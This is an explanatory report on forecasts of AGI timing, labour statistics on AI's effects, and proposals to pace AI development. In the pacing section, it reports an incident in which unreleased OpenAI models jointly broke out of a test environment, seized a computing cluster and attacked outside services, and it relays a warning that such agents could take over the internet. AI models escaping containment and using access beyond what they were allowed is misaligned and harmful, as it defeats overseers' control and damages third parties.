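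Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that inventing AI methods, building products and getting people and organisations to adopt those products each have their own speed limits. They expect the economic effects to take decades. AGI in a laboratory in 2027 would not by itself refute their argument about adoption. Their 2026 article about AI agents is more directly relevant to whether AGI could arrive within a year. In it, they expect open-ended research to hold back progress in AI.

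The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits how well anybody can do. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would do so by the end of November 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably level with superforecasters, though not clearly ahead. The human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how people would have done on newer questions.

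Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even this. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) cites evidence that an earlier model almost exactly copied the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. An AI that repeats the market's price can match good forecasters without being able to replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore not clearly failed, but it is closer to failing than many people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that as late as February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on this test by 2028.

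Other critics doubt the forecasters' motives. The technology writer Paris Marx, whom wennerberg also quotes, calls the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. Companies do benefit when people think their products are powerful, but that incentive explains Christiano's forecasts less well, because he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms until their security improves.

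The main forecasts look less contradictory with their events written out.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists and is on sale | Roughly 2% by the end of 2027, if spread evenly |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI research feeds on itself without more chips or data | 10–20% within three years |
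| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence, with no slowdown | About 33% within a year |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with no substantial slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Differences in wording cannot fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Christiano and the AI Futures Project are forecasting something close to what the panel experts had in mind, and the panel's requirement that AGI be on sale can hardly account for the difference between 35% and 2%. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

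### How earlier forecasts did

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

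| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

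Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts missed. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he assumed a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points. A score that goes from 5% to 10% in six months and keeps doubling reaches 80% after two years, but someone who adds five points every six months will expect only 25%.

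Forecasters also look too cautious because Todd scored their December forecasts in October 2026. By then, AI progress could already have proved a forecast too low, but a forecast that was too high could still come true by December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too high. But a gap like the one on FrontierMath is far too large for the timing to explain.

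AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Of its five settled predictions, four failed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website collects the most prominent predictions it can find and had settled very few of them, so it is a poor guide to forecasters in general. It also grades a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true, so its grades are compatible with Todd's view that company heads are usually right but early.

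### "AI 2027" and an early miss

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions that could be checked. In February 2026, two of its creators estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

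The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the real best score was 74.5%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

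*AI 2027* shows coding fully automated by about the beginning of 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year, roughly 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 28 and 44 months, arriving in August 2027 and December 2028. Many people regarded the scenario as wild in 2025, but it has turned out to be too fast by a modest factor.

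Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and they had to choose how to combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%. They also warned that slower growth in chips and staff could push the dates back. One of the slowest measures in February was how much AI speeds up AI research, but by November Lifland and colleagues had used METR's estimate to put it five months ahead of the scenario.

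Cotra erred in the other direction, by predicting too little progress. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would bring it to 24 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 68 hours by December, and if it doubled every three months, it would reach about 120.

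In March, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. Some forecasts become harder to check as AI improves, and METR has so few hard tasks left that it may never be able to say whether this one was right.

### What a good record proves

People who predict benchmark scores well are not necessarily better at predicting when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025's results about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

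Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Erdil are an example. Erdil predicts later dates mostly because he thinks benchmarks leave out much of what AI needs to do, so another year of high scores would not be strong evidence against his view. Todd's record is a reason to trust a forecast of the next FrontierMath score, but forecasting AGI also requires estimating how much the tests leave out, and past benchmark results can't be used to check that estimate.

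Mathematics provides some evidence of what AI can do beyond the tests. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and in August 2025 or later he gave a Millennium Prize problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027. The gap turned out to be small. That is a reason to doubt forecasts that rely on a similar gap in other fields, although computers can check a proof but not whether a business plan or a research programme was worth pursuing.

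Forecasts about the economy were more accurate than forecasts about AI's abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he finds none so far. The record therefore gives more reason to move up forecasts of when AI will pass a given test than to expect quick effects on society.

Many forecasts of AGI have already failed. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many others. But until AGI exists, only forecasts that put it too early can be proven wrong. A 1970 forecast of AGI in 2100 has not failed yet, though it would be 70 years off if AGI arrived in 2030. The failures so far therefore don't show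 whether forecasters more often predict AGI too early or too late.

### Who forecasts, and whom they listen to

People who think AGI is close are more likely than those who think it is far away to work at AI companies, join safety organisations and write forecasts about AI, so forecasts from these groups may be skewed toward early dates. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety, a respected forecasting team, was drawn from people with an interest in AI. Superforecasters avoid this selection bias, but they earned their reputation on questions about the near future, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

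Forecasters also read each other, and in November five people and groups moved in the same direction in less than two weeks, partly because of the same report. METR published that report, an assessment of Anthropic, on 5 November. The AI Futures Project cited it when bringing its dates forward on 10 November. Patel cited it three days later in an essay in which he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help. Christiano appeared on Patel's podcast on 16 November. The next day, Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview had added to his reasons for expecting transformative events within months.

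A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*N* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.7, *N* is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding another 90 forecasters like them barely changes it. The 0.7 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure, but people who share a report, a model and a circle of friends are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

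Social influence can also keep people from voicing their forecasts. When wennerberg asked at a book talk why critics of data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. An academic or official who privately takes a 2027 date seriously has a reason to keep quiet in front of an audience like that. Mowshowitz thinks many of November's changes were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. If he is right, the sudden agreement came from people who had waited until it was respectable to say what the evidence already suggested.

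## What labour statistics show about AI so far

Payroll and tax records can show whether jobs are disappearing, but they are much less useful for explaining why. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after American interest rates began to rise. Technology companies were also ending a hiring boom, and remote work had made it easier to move office jobs abroad. Any of these changes could reduce hiring, so comparing employment before and after ChatGPT's release reveals little about AI's effect. The better studies compare groups of workers whom AI should affect differently.

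### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divide them into five groups.

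The sample shows no sign of mass job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

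The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not from young workers leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude, and there is no similar pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The declines are also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

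A gap of this size can barely affect national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those workers therefore equals about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect. The table shows how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

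| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0% (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring because they most affect occupations such as construction, where AI can do little of the work. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists accept that rates affect overall employment but do not think they explain this fall. However, their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes mostly from effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

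Earlier over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap hardly changes when the economists leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. Outsourcing is harder to measure directly, but the pattern also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely, such as receptionist and bank teller, which employers can't easily move abroad.

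Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. The adjustment removes that effect, but it may also remove some of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9% and 18% as the ends of a range and do not claim that AI caused either figure.

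Timing is also disputed. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT and did not clearly fall faster afterwards, according to Outsource Accelerator's *ChatGPT didn’t trigger the hiring slowdown, NY Fed study Says*. The payroll data also show a decline that began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came later and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

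The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Some entry-level jobs may also have moved to new, smaller firms outside the ADP sample.

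### Denmark and the American job mix

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ask workers whether they use AI chatbots instead of inferring it from their occupation. They link the survey answers to Danish employment records and compare changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not. The first version of the study covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, surveyed in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

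Earnings and hours did not change measurably. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even for intensive users, early-career jobs and workplaces that invested heavily.

This design accounts well for interest rates and over-hiring, because both groups work in the same country and in similarly exposed occupations. It is less able to detect damage to a whole occupation. If customers start asking a chatbot instead of paying an accountant, accountants who use AI may lose as much work as those who don't, and comparing the two groups would show no difference.

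The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when the gap in the American Community Survey was still close to zero. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether ADP's larger gap is typical and what happened after 2024.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how American workers are spread across occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should make up a shrinking share of employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the labour market was mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026, the Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This kind of measure would detect a collapse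 in office work, whatever caused it, but could easily miss a shortfall equal to 1% of jobs. It also cannot show whether an occupation would have grown without AI.

Headline employment figures are even harder to interpret. The United States added 64,000 jobs in November 2025, while unemployment rose to 4.6%, a four-year high (Axios, *U.S. economy adds 64,000 jobs in November, unemployment rate at 4-year high*, 2025). Employers wanted fewer workers, but Horsley (2025), NPR's chief economics correspondent, points out that retirement and lower immigration had also reduced the number of people looking for work. A single monthly total cannot separate these causes or show how much AI contributed.

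A rough calculation shows why AI's effect on national productivity would also be hard to see. The Straits Times cites research in which customer support staff resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI's help. People did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, according to Todd's review of forecasts. If those tasks all went 15% faster, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 0.9%. That is about 0.3% a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release, which is small compared with ordinary swings in productivity growth.

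### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is among the first jobs a chatbot should be able to take over. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs finds that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* gives 70 quarterly readings since 2009. Employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline started in rich countries.

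At first glance, the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, looks different. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the country's contact centre association counted 1.68 million full-time employees in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. The association's president said this growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement".

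Both figures can be right. Suppose there were 10 million call centre workers in the world at the peak, 1.6 million of them in the Philippines. A 5.3% fall would be a loss of 530,000 jobs. If the Philippines gained 100,000 over the same period, other countries would have lost 630,000 of their 8.4 million, or 7.5%.

The two organisations also count different things. Revelio Labs builds its workforce data from public online profiles, according to WRDS's *Revelio Labs*, while the association's total includes work such as accounting and human resources. Some of the people the association counts may not be working. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes "floating status", which lets Philippine employers suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees allege that one company did this to at least 1,500 people after it lost a client.

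Employment growth in the wider Philippine outsourcing industry is slowing too, from 8.2% in 2023 to 3.7% in 2025. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and its trade association, IBPAP (2026), had aimed for 2.5 million by 2028. In July 2026, it lowered that to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reports that the association blamed both AI and foreign competition. The Straits Times calculates that reaching the old target would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, so some of the cut corrects an overambitious plan. American proposals to discourage offshoring may also be making clients hesitate.

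The table shows what would distinguish replacement by AI from a shift between countries.

| Observation | If AI is replacing staff | If the work is moving abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre jobs worldwide | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Jobs in countries that take in outsourced work | Grow more slowly, then fall | Rise by about as much as other countries lose |
| Enquiries that people answer | Fall, even if customers ask as much as before | Stay level |
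| Companies in the same country with and without AI support | Those with AI cut staff faster | Little difference |

The worldwide fall points to AI rather than offshoring, since moving a job from Ohio to Manila does not reduce the global total. But data from online profiles could show a decline that did not happen. Suppose 80% of American agents have a profile and 40% of Filipino agents do. Moving 100,000 jobs from the United States to the Philippines would remove 80,000 profiles and add 40,000, so the data would show a loss of 40,000 jobs. Reweighting the data can correct this if the weights are accurate. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology* describes such a correction for the company's American statistics.

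Revelio Labs also compares call centre employment with other office work within middle-income countries, which doesn't depend on adding up countries. The two moved in step until ChatGPT's release. Since then, call centre employment has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. A shift of work towards these countries should have produced the opposite result, and a general slump would have hurt both kinds of job. Other causes remain possible, such as better self-service websites, but AI is probably responsible for at least part of the decline. Figures on enquiries and on individual companies' use of AI would provide a stronger test.

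American data are less useful for telling the two explanations apart. The number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Either AI or offshoring could explain that. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, shows that employment held up better among older representatives than among young ones. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because an employer that shrinks by not replacing people who leave will mostly exclude newcomers, whatever its reason for shrinking.

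Call centres can shrink unusually quickly by not replacing staff who leave. Contact Center Pipeline puts yearly staff turnover at 30–45%. At 30%, a centre that stopped hiring would keep 49% of its staff after two years (0.7² = 0.49) without dismissing anyone. Layoff statistics could therefore stay flat while the occupation halved. Of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who move to other work, only 10.8% reach better-paid jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data.

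### Widespread use, limited effects

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to 50% of American workers say they use AI. Together with Todd's figure of 5.7% of tasks, this suggests that many people use AI for a small part of their work. The share of workers who have tried AI is therefore much larger than the share of work it has taken over.

The remaining delay, or diffusion lag, is partly the time organisations need to change how they work. Early electric factories show why this can take decades. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the factory around the flow of work instead of the shafts.

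So far, employees have mostly used chatbots to do their existing jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* finds that Danish employers have adapted to AI mainly by reorganising tasks and adding new ones, such as checking its output. Ayeng reports that contact centre executives in the Philippines rank a lack of suitably skilled staff as the main obstacle to wider use of AI, ahead of cost and poor data.

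More capable AI might spread faster than electric motors did, but call centres give reason to doubt that the delay will disappear. Their work suits chatbots well, yet their employment has fallen by only about 2% a year since its peak, compared with 3.4% a year in the earlier example of an occupation that halves over 20 years.

### Do calm statistics mean slow change?

People who expect slow change can point to years of small effects. Chatbots spread unusually fast and employers invested in them, yet the Danish records show no change in hours or pay. If the main obstacles are trust, regulation and the reorganisation of work, a better model will not remove them in a few months, and the past four years are a fair guide to the next few.

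Those who expect a sharp break reply that labour statistics describe the effects of older AI. The Danish surveys ended when the best models could complete tasks that take people minutes, and the ADP data stop in June 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since July, so the newest abilities have had almost no time to affect employment. Job displacement could also grow steadily for some time before it was visible in national statistics. If AI had displaced 0.5% of workers by mid-2026, which would be very hard to detect, and that share doubled every six months, it would reach 2% a year later and an unmistakable 8% after two years.

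This reply is right that calm statistics are weak evidence about the next year. Suppose calm statistics are certain if no break is coming and 80% likely a year before one. Seeing them would then lower a 16% chance of a break to only about 13%. However, they are not evidence for a break either. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain why employers will adopt the next models much faster than the last ones, and the new models' greater ability is only part of an explanation.

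Some observations over the coming year would favour one side or the other.

| Observation | Favours slow change | Favours a coming break |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 | Settles near 19% or narrows | Widens faster |
| Exposed workers over 25 | Keep pace with others | Fall behind as well |
| Dismissals in exposed occupations | Stay low | Rise while the rest of the economy is healthy |
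| Share of work tasks done with AI | Grows by a few points | Multiplies within months |
| Employers that use AI heavily | Keep about as many staff as similar employers | Cut staff much faster |

Faint signs of the second and third changes have already appeared. In the ADP firms with records since 2021, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 fell by about 7% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, though adjusting for education removes most of this difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence that layoffs have risen among exposed graduates in California. They update their employment indicators every month, so a faster decline among young workers should appear there well before it affects the national unemployment rate.

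## Attempts to slow or pace AI development

Most forecasts of early AGI assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. People have tried to slow it since 2023, and some heads of AI companies joined them in the second half of 2026. So far, these efforts have only delayed individual models by weeks.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter started a public debate and more than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced a new AI company four months later.

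In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, because companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of AI development based on how well institutions are coping, but complains that nobody knows what this means in practice. IFP, an American think tank, suggests a conditional version in which the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI paced this way might still improve much faster than it does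 today.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in July in which unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

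He thinks extra time would have achieved little in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe the relevant faults directly, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument works better for laboratory research than for government. Officials could have used the time since 2023 to train inspectors, draft laws and work out how to verify an agreement, none of which requires a capable model. The employees who signed the July statement asked for tools that still did not exist three years after the first letter.

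Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
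3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably. According to IFP, Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, has also suggested that he would support managing the pace of AI, though this does not commit the company.

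At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company could keep these promises and still develop AI as fast as it can. The accord's main contribution to pacing is that it may bring outside inspectors into more companies.

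### Five principles and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) quotes many of the details.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
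| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or organisations they license test the models; the government can block a release, or training and use inside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits them |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Models that reach certain capability levels need matching improvements in safety and security |

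According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

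In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes that self-improving AI would go through six more generations before reaching a critical level, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

The real delay could be much shorter, because researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait would delay research by 2.3 days, and six waits would delay it by two weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, six waits would delay it by six weeks. A waiting period therefore causes the most delay when self-improvement is fastest. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly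 have little reason to object, since on their view the rule would cause little delay.

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of several measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher; about 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
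| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the figure for the cap. The other figures come from Lifland, who thinks the cap figure is slightly too low. All of them are rough. Using its model, the same group had estimated a less than 4% chance of the acceleration it now infers from METR's findings, so it may also misjudge how well measures to slow AI development would work.

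### Other appeals, and one shelved model

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Leading AI companies have rarely held back a product because of safety tests. But a company that cancels a release can still use the model in its own research, which is the use that Amodei's waiting period would restrict.

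International statements have had less effect. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If AGI arrived within a year, the framework might come too late to affect its arrival.

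A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week, which put pressure on Anthropic but did not create a rule for any AI company.

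Public opinion favours slower AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Politicians could cite this poll when proposing limits, but people who say AI is moving too fast have not necessarily accepted the drawbacks of a particular limit, such as later medical treatments or a smaller lead over China.

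### What a speed limit would measure

Training compute, counted as a number of operations, is the simplest thing to regulate. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule based only on that threshold would miss them. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but says compute is still an important basis for AI research.

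Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead, IT之家 reports. How long that threshold would last depends on how fast algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which is at the low end of current estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a sixfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ operations achieve what 10²⁶ achieve now |
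|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |

If a legislature takes two years to lower the threshold, the new one could therefore already be out of date. These averages may overstate the gains for people with few chips, because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger.

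A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many models above the threshold could be far behind the frontier.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

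Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three problems. Loss ignores what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. A company can also change the figure by altering how it trains or tests a model. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. These OpenAI models show how much loss can miss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
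|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
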